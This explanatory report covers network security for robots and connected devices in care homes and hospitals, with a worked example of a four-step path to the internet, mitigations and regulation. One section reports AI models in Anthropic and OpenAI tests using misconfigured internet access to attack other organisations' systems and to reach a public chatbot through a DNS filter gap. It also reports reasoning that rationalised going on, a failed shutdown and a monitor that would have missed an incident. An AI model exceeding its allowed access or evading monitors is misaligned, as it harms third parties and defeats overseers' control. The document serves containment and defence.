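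The break-in through a neighbour's Wi-Fi in Washington remains the most instructive recent case for office computers. Few recent published tests seem to follow a path all the way from an office robot or heating controller to the staff network. Consultancies may well carry out such tests every week, but the clients who pay for the reports have little to gain from letting their tenants, insurers and competitors read them.

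### The robot flaw database

Counting flaws across many products avoids some problems of single cases. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public catalogue of known weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the catalogue's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
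|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| In robots: open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| In robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| In robots: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 records required physical access to the hardware. Most of the 229 others that don't work from a distance probably require the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software. The first row includes drones and AI software, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of robot flaws work from a distance. The second row is the better figure for robots, and it is high enough to make the network a building owner's first concern.

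The 49.8% figure is a minimum because it counts only flaws with "confirmed evidence of a fix". The other 128 records include flaws that nobody has fixed and others that a maker may have fixed without announcing it. The equivalent figure for AI software was 90%. Better record-keeping may explain some of the difference, since software projects often publish every change and robot makers rarely do. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that robot makers often leave flaws unpatched for years, and the cases of Hypershell and the early Unitree reports fit that description.

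A record might concern a laboratory robot with twelve owners or a robot vacuum with a million. The share of records with a confirmed fix therefore can't be converted into a share of robots, and one team that reports many findings can change it. The March 2026 study of three consumer robots produced 38 findings. If none were already in the database and its organisers added them all, they would make up 13% of the robot records. If none of the 38 had a confirmed fix, the overall share with one would fall from 49.8% to 43.3%.

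The count depends as much on the rules for including a flaw. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an earlier catalogue that held more than 280 robot flaws, compared with 255 robot-specific records in the new one. The earlier count was higher because that catalogue also admitted weaknesses, a looser category than vulnerabilities, not because robots have since become safer.

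The new database also has a commercial connection, because the security company VicOne helped to build it. VicOne calls the community "vendor-neutral" in *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*. According to the community's description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise its robot-hacking event. VicOne stands to gain if buyers worry about robots. But the database is open, so other people can recount the records, and the organisers stress that the safety figure is their own judgement and that the 81 flaws are not proven attacks.

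### Which rates can be estimated

Most of this evidence includes a count of cases but not of everything that could have been a case, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

| Question | Best public figure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| How many large Polish public hospitals had stolen staff passwords in circulation? | 29 of 50 | A sound rate for those 50 hospitals |
| How many published robot flaws have a fix? | At least 127 of 255 | A minimum for the database, not for robots in use |
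| How many hospitals had a TUG server on the internet? | "Several" among hundreds | Probably at least 1% in early 2022, with no upper limit |
| How many UK imaging systems respond from the internet? | More than 30 | A minimum number, with no total to compare it with |
| How many care homes or offices have an unintended path? | None | No estimate |
| How often do attackers use a robot to enter a building's network? | None | No estimate |

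The last question is the one a hospital's managers would most like answered, and the absence of reported attacks does less to answer it than they might hope. Take 300 hospitals with the same delivery robot. Assume that intruders have used the robot at one hospital in ten, and that one intrusion in fifty is both noticed and made public. The chance that no case has become public is:

(1 − 0.1 × 0.02)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%

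So 30 hospitals could have had intruders and, more likely than not, there would still be no public record of any. The inputs are invented, and the true rate of intrusion may be close to zero. The calculation shows only that a lack of public reports is compatible with either 30 affected hospitals or almost none.

Published tests exaggerate how weak the average device is, because testers pick products they expect to break and security companies have more reason to publish a dramatic result than a dull one. Attacks look rarer than they are, because some victims keep quiet and some intruders are never noticed. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

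A random sample would show how common unintended paths are far better than another large scan would. If a regulator picked 100 care homes at random, sent a tester to each and found an unintended path in 30, the true share for all homes would probably lie between about 21% and 39%. The testers would miss some paths, so even that range would be too low. It would still be the first real estimate for care homes, and the regulator could publish it without naming any of them.

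## When the AI on the device acts, rather than an outside attacker

A survey of care homes would count their unintended network paths but wouldn't show who might use them. The known users have been people. Criminals changed the settings of the supermarket freezers, and researchers opened the TUG robots' cameras and altered the Eiliko's memory. Anyone containing an embodied AI system also has to ask what happens if the device's own model uses a connection nobody meant it to have.

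The AI model on a device could use an unintended network path by mistake. For example, a hospital delivery robot might lose the staff Wi-Fi on the third floor, and its model might join the guest network to finish the delivery. A model could also follow an instruction that somebody planted on a sign or in an email. Or it could use the path because that helps with its task, although nobody asked it to. The traffic might look the same at the hospital's firewall in all three cases.

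The model's abilities affect which paths matter. If a robot's model can write and run programs, it could set up a relay between the robot's two connections itself, so a defender has less reason to assume that nobody will bother to do so.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Some of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind announced its latest on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable such model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the system had a 96% success rate picking and packing parts in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz. According to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026), Google also intends the model for less orderly places. Success on a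 production line is weak evidence of how a robot would do in a place like a hospital ward.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which the models operated a simulated Unitree G1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none left any laundry in the washing machine.

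Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% across 16 tasks in tests by the company XDOF on two-armed robots, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robots, but finds most real-robot tasks unsolved.

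A robot's clumsiness is a poor guide to what its model could do on a network. Artificial Analysis ran the language models in software that lets them write and run code, a skill also useful for exploring a network. A hospital could buy a robot that drops plates but is controlled by a model that is very good with computers.

XDOF's tasks also show how a planted instruction might reach a robot. One requires the robot to follow an instruction hidden on a red note. The same ability would let it read a note that a visitor had left on a trolley, so its model has to distinguish an order from the owner from an order by anyone with a pen. Google has released a test of how well robots' models resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules. EconoTimes gives Google's own figure of 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. If that meant one success in 200 independent attempts, a person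 who tried 138 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.995¹³⁸ ≈ 0.50, or 50%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a phrase that fails once will often fail again and anyone can reuse a phrase that works. Still, visitors to a busy hospital could make 138 attempts in a week.

### When the model runs on the robot

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that runs on the robot itself, for jobs where the internet connection is missing or too slow. Containing such a model means limiting the paths out of the robot: its maker's cloud, a mobile modem, Bluetooth, the lift server and other robots nearby.

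A model that only produces movements has no direct way to use most of these paths. To send a network message, it would need another program on the robot to convert its output into one, and the maker decides whether to include such a program. A model that can run code or call other software is much harder to contain. Parada also describes different types of robots that communicate to share a job, so a buyer has to ask how they communicate and whether their messages can leave the building.

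A robot with hands might add a network path physically, for example by plugging in a cable or pressing the button that pairs a new device. In the simulated test, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart's fixture correctly in all ten attempts. Plugging in a network cable takes more precision, so this result is only weak evidence that a robot could do it.

### When the model runs in the cloud

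A model in a data centre is already outside the building, and it has whatever internet access its operator gives it. The robot can't work without its link to the model, so the hospital has to limit what the model can reach in the building.

Google offers its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to developers through its online services. The model watches the room, works out the steps of a job and passes them to a movement model. Hansen and Xu (2026) stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a robot has to time its decisions to match the physical world. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, notes that language models are still slow between commands, partly because of internet speeds. Makers therefore have a reason to put the planner in the cloud and keep the quick reactions on the robot.

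| Where the model runs | What containment has to limit | If the owner cuts the internet link |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | The robot's outward connections | The robot keeps working, without updates |
| In the cloud | The commands the robot accepts, and what it can reach in the building | The robot stops |
| Planner in the cloud, movement model on the robot | Both | The robot may finish its current step but gets no new plan |

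The link that carries commands from the AI planner to the robot matters as much as the firewall. Researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed at driving a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Newer models have narrowed that gap, but such a controller is also a convenient place to set limits. If it accepts only "go to ward 5" and "stop", a planner that makes a mistake can send the robot to the wrong ward, whereas a planner with a full login to the robot's computer can use every connection that computer has.

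### Whether a robot's own AI has used an unintended path

None of the prominent robot cases, from the TUG to the Eiliko, shows a robot's own model finding and using an unintended path. The closest is Alias Robotics' experiment with an AI security tool on a G1, but people chose that tool, installed it and assigned its task.

As with outside attackers, the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has never happened. The best evidence of what a model does with a connection left open by accident comes from AI companies' test networks, where the models had no bodies.

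#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking skills in exercises where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside company built some of these exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online, and some models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

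Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had missed a fourth, from January, because its first search overlooked some records. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's view of the behaviour became harsher. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had found was simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was judging its own products, but a company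 protecting its reputation would be unlikely to replace a mild verdict with a severe one.

The three models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped after it recognised that its surroundings were real, although it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the exercise network could reach it.

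Building owners should worry most about Opus 4.7's mistake. For example, a hospital robot's model might find that it can reach the heating controls and treat that as permission to use them. Clear instructions may help, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic tightened its test environments, increased its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that run models without the usual safeguards. It also added tests for these behaviours before release and gave METR, an independent research group, access to investigate. In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to leave a connection open and trust the model. One of Anthropic's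 monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online. The model's behaviour is relevant here, but the institute had given it internet access on purpose, so the network path was intended.

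#### OpenAI's two incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models in another cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, they reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software components. This service played the same part as the cleaner's phone in the window-cleaning example. The models compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

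The second incident, on 20 September, is more relevant to robots because the task did not involve an attack. A model in training had to search a stored copy of the web. It sent questions to a public chatbot through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

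Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

In October, OpenAI said it would stop giving its frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, and 日本時事新聞 summarises its main changes. OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, so a single gap no longer lets a model out, and it has its strongest models keep trying to get past the blocks. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds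 of an order, and output also stops if that system fails. OpenAI says that during research it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

### How far this carries over to a care home or hospital

Most of the differences are reassuring. The AI companies were testing some of the most capable models, often without the safeguards that customers get, and gave them tools for running programs and using networks. Many delivery robots need little more than a map and a way to avoid people. Most of the incidents also began with an instruction to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives that instruction.

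OpenAI's September incident weakens the last point. The model was doing an ordinary research task, and the open connection was useful for it. A care home's robot could have a similar reason to use an unintended path, for instance if its usual server was down and it could look up a resident's timetable through another device.

A hospital can't use the Anthropic figures to estimate how often this would happen. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, because four runs of one test attacked the same target. But Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because the models could have obtained internet access, and did not establish that they all had. The runs were also hacking exercises, which don't represent a robot's normal work.

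A building falls furthest short of the AI companies in supervision. The companies kept detailed records of what their models did and had staff who could interpret those records, yet Anthropic found its January incident only in August. A care home with two people on duty at night has no such records, and neither person would know what normal network traffic looks like at night.

The network fault carries over most directly. Anthropic's models were wrongly told that their network had no internet connection. A hospital's network plan can be wrong in the same way about a robot's modem or the link between two VLANs. The model's capability affects the consequences of the fault, but not whether it occurs.

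### What containment should aim at

People who think ordinary network security is enough have a good case. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls OpenAI's July breakout "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. A firewall rule blocks a forbidden connection whether an intruder or the robot's model starts it, so a hospital doesn't need to predict what the model will do.

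OpenAI has far more security staff than any care home, yet it had two failures in three months. Somebody had got the fundamentals wrong, as McKerchar could point out, but a care home will get them wrong too, so its safety shouldn't depend on a single rule being right.

One approach to isolation assumes that a capable AI system is inside the network. Its advocates can point to Anthropic's runs, which each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A human tester might give up on a tedious route after an afternoon, but a network plan cannot count that route as safe from a model that keeps trying. AI tools already find flaws in consumer robots within hours. Robots also stay in service for years, and an update could give a harmless delivery robot a far more capable model without anyone rewiring the building. Playground estimates that relative robot capabilities rose more than ninefold in three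 months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The estimate covers robot control rather than network skills, but improvements in both come from the same general-purpose models.

This standard is expensive, and even a strict version can't guarantee complete isolation because of side channels. The money would do more good elsewhere if a robot's model only follows a map, but the assumption already looks reasonable for a humanoid controlled by a language model that can run code.

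Others would put physical harm first. A robot with no network connection can still knock over a frail resident, who could die from a broken hip. Juraj Janosik of ESET told Computer Weekly that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits should work by fixed rules outside the AI's control. The AI can choose how to do a job, he says, but "it should never decide whether fundamental safety rules apply". Google gives the AI more of a role. Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects people nearby and triggers a safe stop if someone comes too close. This is a useful extra layer, but the model could misjudge the scene and fail to trigger the stop.

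The timings from OpenAI support a separate stop on the robot, because network monitoring may be fast enough to protect patient records but far too slow to prevent injuries to patients. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 35 metres in the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for a halt, enough to cross a ward. In the two and a half hours of the September incident, it could have covered nine kilometres.

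Physical safety measures can't replace network security, though. For example, an intruder could have used the default password on the safety controller of MiR robots to access the robots' safety features. A fleet server can also repeat one mistake on forty robots, while an emergency button stops only the robot it is on.

A hospital with simple delivery robots should start with ordinary network security and an emergency stop that neither the AI nor the network can override. If it later puts a language model with access to tools in charge of those robots, it should assume that the model will try any connection it can reach. If a robot is run from the cloud, the hospital also needs to know what the robot does when the connection drops. Cutting the connection as a safety measure could injure a patient whom the robot is helping out of bed.

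## Finding and closing unintended paths

A hospital has to find a robot's connections before it can decide which ones to cut. Network scans and floor plans help, but much of the work is asking people what they installed and why.

### How to find the paths

An inventory should list every connection, not just every device. A delivery robot might have five: its Wi-Fi, its Bluetooth, a mobile modem, the network socket under its casing and the radio that calls the lift. For each one, the operator records what it connects to, who pays for it and who can switch it off. A contractor's SIM card is easy to miss because it doesn't appear on the building's phone bill. The surest way to find a contractor's router is to walk through the plant rooms and ask about every box with an aerial.

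Owners can find many radios by reading a device's documents. EU law requires the instructions for radio equipment to list the frequency bands it uses, so a mobile band in a lawnmower's manual reveals a modem. In the US, the FCC's public approval records often include photographs of a device's circuit boards. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, makers of internet-capable medical devices must also give the agency a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. A buyer who obtained such a list for a robot could search it for remote-access programs like the one on the Unitree Go1. None of these documents reveals a connection that the maker left out.

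The next step is to record the device's traffic before installation. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from a robotics institute in Prague, recommends doing this as part of acceptance testing, the checks a buyer makes before accepting a delivery. The buyer captures everything the robot sends when it first starts, lists the services running on it and watches its traffic until the normal pattern is clear. The connections the buyer approves become the robot's allow-list, and monitoring continues after installation to catch departures from the pattern.

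How long to record depends on the device's rarest connection. A one-week recording has about a 23% chance (7 ÷ 30) of catching a link that opens for a moment once a month. The European standard for lift alarms requires a test call at least every three days, so an overnight recording could easily miss one. A restart can trigger rare connections early, as can the update and support session in the hospital version of Ruter's bus test. A laptop on the Wi-Fi won't detect a mobile modem, so finding one still takes a shielded room or a radio receiver.

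Once the device is in use, the operator can compare the network plan, the firewall rules and the actual traffic. A rule that no device has used for months is probably left over from an old installation, and the operator can remove it after checking that it isn't for emergencies. Traffic that isn't in the plan needs an explanation. A planned connection that never appears in the traffic can be more revealing. If the heating contractor fixes faults remotely but the firewall has no record of it, the contractor must be getting in some other way.

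Traffic records contain only the connections that devices have made, so the operator also has to test which others are possible. A tester puts a laptop in the robot's place on the network and tries to reach the lift server, the nurse-call system and the internet. In hospitals, unexpected messages can crash old medical equipment, so testers should agree times with clinical staff and leave alone any device attached to a patient.

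All these checks can miss a path made of several permitted steps. To find one, the operator lists everything the robot can contact, then everything those devices can contact, and continues until no new devices appear. In a care home, one person could probably do this on paper in an afternoon. In a large hospital, programs can do it by reading the settings of switches and firewalls, but they miss anything outside those settings, such as a contractor's SIM card.

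The operator should repeat the work after every change of contractor. The outgoing firm removes its routers, cancels its SIM cards and lists its accounts. The building's staff then change every password the firm knew. The operator records the new firm's equipment in the same way as a new robot. Major updates and building work can also create paths, so a yearly check is sensible even if the contractors stay the same.

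### A worked example: four permitted steps

Suppose a three-storey care home buys a robot to carry laundry and meals. The manager has read about robots that send data to their makers, so the firewall blocks this one from the internet. The robot works without a cloud link, and the network plan describes it as having no internet access.

The robot still has to change floors, so it may contact the lift interface, a small computer in the lift's control cabinet. The lift interface may contact the building controller to check whether the fire alarm is sounding. The building controller may contact a mobile router, which the heating contractor fitted so that the controller could report boiler faults, and the router may contact the internet.

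robot → lift interface → building controller → contractor's router → internet

The robot can reach the internet through four permitted steps, although no single rule connects the two. There is a good reason for each step, and the firms that installed the robot, the lift interface and the heating each saw only their own part. The home's firewall can't block the last step, because that traffic leaves over the mobile network.

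This chain on paper becomes a working connection only if each of the three devices in between passes on the robot's data. The router does so by design, but the building controller normally sends only its own fault reports, and the lift interface only checks the fire alarm's status. Both would need relay software, or settings that make them forward messages. An intruder or a careless installer could set this up, as could the robot's model if it can write and run code. Data could then also travel back along the chain, and an outsider could send commands to the robot.

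An operator can rank such chains by counting the devices that somebody would have to take over or reconfigure. The count here is two, but it would be one if the lift installer had used an ordinary computer that already forwarded messages. A count of zero means the path already works and needs closing today. The count is only a rough guide, since two devices with factory passwords may be easier to take over than one well-maintained device.

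Removing any one of the four steps breaks the chain, but the costs differ. The figures here are invented, like the home.

| Step removed | What the home loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to lift interface | The robot can't change floors | An hour of staff time a day |
| Lift interface to building controller | Fire alarm status over the network | £600 to wire in a contact from the fire panel instead |
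| Building controller to router | Remote reports of boiler faults | £120 for each extra visit, and slower repairs |
| Router to internet | All remote support for the heating | The same, unless staff switch the router on when the firm rings |

The home should replace the link between the lift interface and the building controller with a wire from the fire panel that carries only the alarm signal. The robot could then still use the lift, and the heating firm would still receive fault reports. The £600 is the price of five extra visits from the heating engineer. The fire alarm contractor would have to approve and test the wiring, because a mistake in it could be more dangerous than the network path being closed.

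Closing the robot's chain would still leave the heating controls connected to the internet through the contractor's router. The home should deal with the router separately, perhaps with the timer described earlier. It should also trace the robot's connections again after the cut, because if carers control the robot from an app, another route may run through their phones.

### How small chances add up

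A larger building has many connections that ought to be closed or restricted. Suppose a hospital has 12 of these links, each with a 5% chance of being misconfigured, and the faults are independent. The chance that at least one is open is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%

If a hospital has twelve links and its contractors set up each one correctly 19 times out of 20, it has a 46% chance of at least one open path. Halving the error rate reduces that chance to 26%. Removing six of the links has almost the same effect, and is often easier than making every contractor twice as careful.

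The 5% is invented, and real faults are not independent. A contractor tends to set up every link the same way, with the same password and the same misunderstandings. Devices of one model share flaws, and one wrong setting in a central switch can open several segments. Suppose three contractors set up four links each, and each contractor has a 5% chance of getting all four wrong and otherwise gets all four right. The chance that at least one link is open falls to 14%, but any failure now opens at least four. The average number of open links stays at 0.6.

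Shared faults do more harm when a hospital relies on several barriers in a row. An intruder who must get past four barriers that each fail 5% of the time would find all four open once in 160,000 cases if the failures are independent, but once in 20 if one mistake opens all four. Four firewalls with the same administrator password are not much better than one. A hospital gains more by mixing different kinds of barrier, because a mistake that opens a firewall doesn't reconnect an unplugged cable.

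### What each measure stops and misses

Segmentation stops a compromised robot from contacting most of the building's other machines. CIIRC recommends giving a humanoid its own segment, ideally on a separate switch, and blocking all traffic except approved exceptions. The care home's chain consists entirely of approved exceptions, so segmentation alone would not break it. Segmentation also has no effect on Bluetooth or a mobile modem. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) adds that segmentation doesn't fix a robot's weak login checks, so someone who gets into the robot's segment can still take the robot over. If the switches already support segmentation, setting it up mainly takes a technician's time.

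An outbound allow-list stops a device from contacting unfamiliar servers, and could have kept a Contec monitor from sending patient data to a university's address. It doesn't block anything that arrives through a permitted server, as happened with the Eiliko. The list also needs maintenance, because a robot may stop working when its maker moves its service, and a hurried technician may fix the problem by permitting everything. Many companies share cloud providers' addresses, so a rule based on addresses can let through more than the owner intended.

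Tests suggest that owners can block part of a device's traffic without breaking it. In *Blocking without Breaking* (2021), Anna Maria Mandalari and colleagues tested 31 connected household devices. Sixteen contacted at least one destination they didn't need, and one of them contacted 11. None of the third-party servers were necessary. The other 15 devices contacted only destinations they needed, so an allow-list would only have guarded against new connections. A hospital robot may depend on its cloud more than these products did, so the buyer would have to repeat the test on the robot.

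Removing a radio closes its path permanently. Switching it off in software is less reliable, because an update or a reset may turn it on again. The Unitree G1's telemetry restarts automatically, and an owner would probably have to rewrite the firmware to stop it on the robot itself. CIIRC notes that unauthorised modification voids the warranty. It thinks a rewrite makes sense only for organisations willing to develop and support the robot's software themselves, which rules out nearly every care home. A hospital has more influence before it buys, when it can ask for a version without a modem.

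A one-way link lets data out but no commands in, or the reverse. The wire from the fire panel is a very simple example. A data diode does the same for larger amounts of data, so a patient monitor could send readings to a remote specialist who couldn't change its settings. An outward link still lets the device leak whatever it holds. Most internet software expects a reply to each message, so a diode needs special software on both sides, and it can cost thousands of pounds. A diode can't be used for a robot that takes instructions from the cloud.

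Brokered access limits what a contractor can reach. CIIRC would place the broker in a small separate network between the robot and the internet, so that neither contacts the other directly. DIVD recommends a VPN for contractors who manage building controllers. That is much better than an open login page, but an ordinary VPN may give the contractor access to a whole network, while a broker gives access to one machine. Neither a VPN nor a broker protects against a link that bypasses it, or against a dishonest contractor who has permission to connect.

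An interface that accepts only fixed commands, in this case floor numbers, would suit the care home's lift. It would be very hard to use as a relay because it ignores everything else. But it doesn't block malicious requests for valid floors, so someone who controls the robot could still send the lift to the wrong floor. They could also send a little data through their choice of floors. With eight floors, each request carries three bits, so a 256-bit encryption key would take 86 requests, or nearly an hour and a half at one a minute. This would work only if something on the far side was reading the requests, and staff would probably notice the lift's odd behaviour.

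An action that could hurt someone should also require input from a person nearby. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) suggests a physical signal such as a momentary switch. For example, a nurse might have to hold down a button on a delivery robot to open its medicine drawer. This stops a remote intruder from opening the drawer alone but adds a step to every delivery.

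CIIRC gives no measurements for the arrangement it recommends. A hospital can measure the effect itself by connecting a laptop in the robot's place and counting the machines it can reach before and after each change. If the count falls from 340 to 3, the segmentation is having an effect, but the hospital still has to check what those three machines can reach.

### What owners lose by closing paths

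The strongest practical objection to disconnecting a robot is that it loses security updates and some of its AI functions. For the AI functions, CIIRC suggests running speech and vision models on a computer in the robot's own network segment. This removes one reason for a cloud link but adds another computer to maintain.

Some owners could open the connection for updates on a schedule. A two-hour window each month would leave it open about 0.3% of the time. The hospital could update one robot, record its traffic for a few days and then update the rest. An urgent fix might otherwise wait weeks, so someone needs the authority to open the connection early. A schedule won't work for a robot whose main model runs in the cloud.

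Remote monitoring is harder to give up, and sometimes it should stay. Britain's analogue phone network is due to close at the end of January 2027, so lift alarms and residents' emergency pendants are moving to digital lines and mobile connections. A trapped resident's call for help may depend on an unfamiliar SIM in a lift cabinet. The manager should ring the lift company before removing it, and someone should make a test call after any change.

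An independent alarm for a pharmacy's refrigerator could be as simple as a temperature sensor that can only send text messages. The sensor adds a mobile connection to the building, but that connection doesn't lead to the refrigerator or the robot. The US agencies' warning gives hospitals a reason to pay for such an alarm. Chris Butera of CISA, quoted in Climate Control News' *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (2026), said every organisation that depends on refrigeration should assume it could be a target.

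Small homes can fairly object that most of this advice assumes an IT department. A manager without technical staff could still put the robot on a guest Wi-Fi network that isolates devices from each other, provided the robot works there. They could also list every box with an aerial and ask each supplier in writing how its equipment connects to the outside and who can log in. These jobs cost little and would probably reveal the contractor's router in the worked example, though perhaps not the whole chain. Recording network traffic needs a specialist, whom several homes could share.

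If a home can't get an answer from a robot's supplier, it can reasonably buy a different robot, which may be the cheapest measure.

### The rules in December 2026

Several laws affect what connections a product may have, though some will come too late for robots already in use.

| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026; design rules begin on 11 December 2027 |
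| EU radio equipment rules on cybersecurity | Makers of internet-connected radio equipment | In force since 1 August 2025, until the Cyber Resilience Act takes over on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| US section 524B | Makers of internet-capable medical devices | In force for new applications since 29 March 2023 |
| UK product security law | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer products | In force since 29 April 2024 |
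| US restriction on foreign-made robots | Makers and importers of new models | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | A published international standard |

A care home that buys a robot today gets only part of the Cyber Resilience Act's protection. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that products put on the market before the design rules take effect are exempt from them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that a later "substantial modification" would bring such a product under the full Act. An update that gave a delivery robot a new AI model might count as one if it changed the robot's intended purpose.

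The reporting duties do cover older products, even those the maker no longer supports. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. This should help owners learn of attacks sooner. But the care home's chain could form from products without flaws, and then no maker would have a flaw to report. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have separate EU rules.

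Until the design rules begin, the radio equipment rules partly fill the gap by requiring certain products to protect networks and personal data and to guard against fraud. They can also cover equipment that reaches the internet through another device. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals them on the day the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, but authorities can still check products sold while they were in force.

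The Machinery Regulation deals with injuries more directly. According to a summary by Nemko, a testing company, it requires that connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot maker would therefore have to consider what a faulty fleet server or lift link could make the robot do. In its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the European machine-tool association CECIMO asked the Commission in January to delay the cybersecurity parts until December 2027 because the technical standards were not ready. The request seems to have failed, since an autumn notice from the Swedish research institute RISE still gives January 2027 as the start date.

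EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU took the detailed requirements for machines whose AI performs a safety function out of the AI Act, and that it must add them to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These requirements could cover a robot's system for detecting people. In the meantime, the general safety requirements will apply to it.

Section 524B of the US medical device law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for handling newly found flaws, provide updates and supply a list of the software in each device. The meaning of "can" has been disputed. In a 2024 draft, the FDA included devices able to connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means". Healthcare IT News' *FDA gets granular with draft medical device premarket approval update* lists Bluetooth and network sockets among the features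 that counted as an ability to connect.

The medical device maker Iradimed objected that the FDA's broad reading of section 524B would cover a device that can't get online without someone else's attachment, according to the regulatory affairs association RAPS (2024). The objection has some merit for a simple device with one port. But unintended paths often depend on such attachments, so the broad reading addresses them better. A robot that only delivers medicines is probably not a medical device, so section 524B probably wouldn't apply to it.

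The UK law is narrower. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists three requirements: no universal default or easily guessed passwords, a published way to report security problems, and a published minimum period for updates. The law covers consumer products and excludes medical devices, so a companion robot sold to households would have to comply, but a hospital robot sold only to businesses probably would not. None of the three requirements obliges a maker to let the owner switch off a modem.

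According to the FCC (2026), new models of foreign-made mobile robots generally can't get the approval they need for sale in the US, whatever country they come from. Owners can keep the robots they have, and shops can keep selling models that are already approved. According to Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*, the definition covers robots over 4.4 pounds that can move, avoid obstacles and connect to a network, and that a person can operate remotely, so it wouldn't include a wall-mounted camera.

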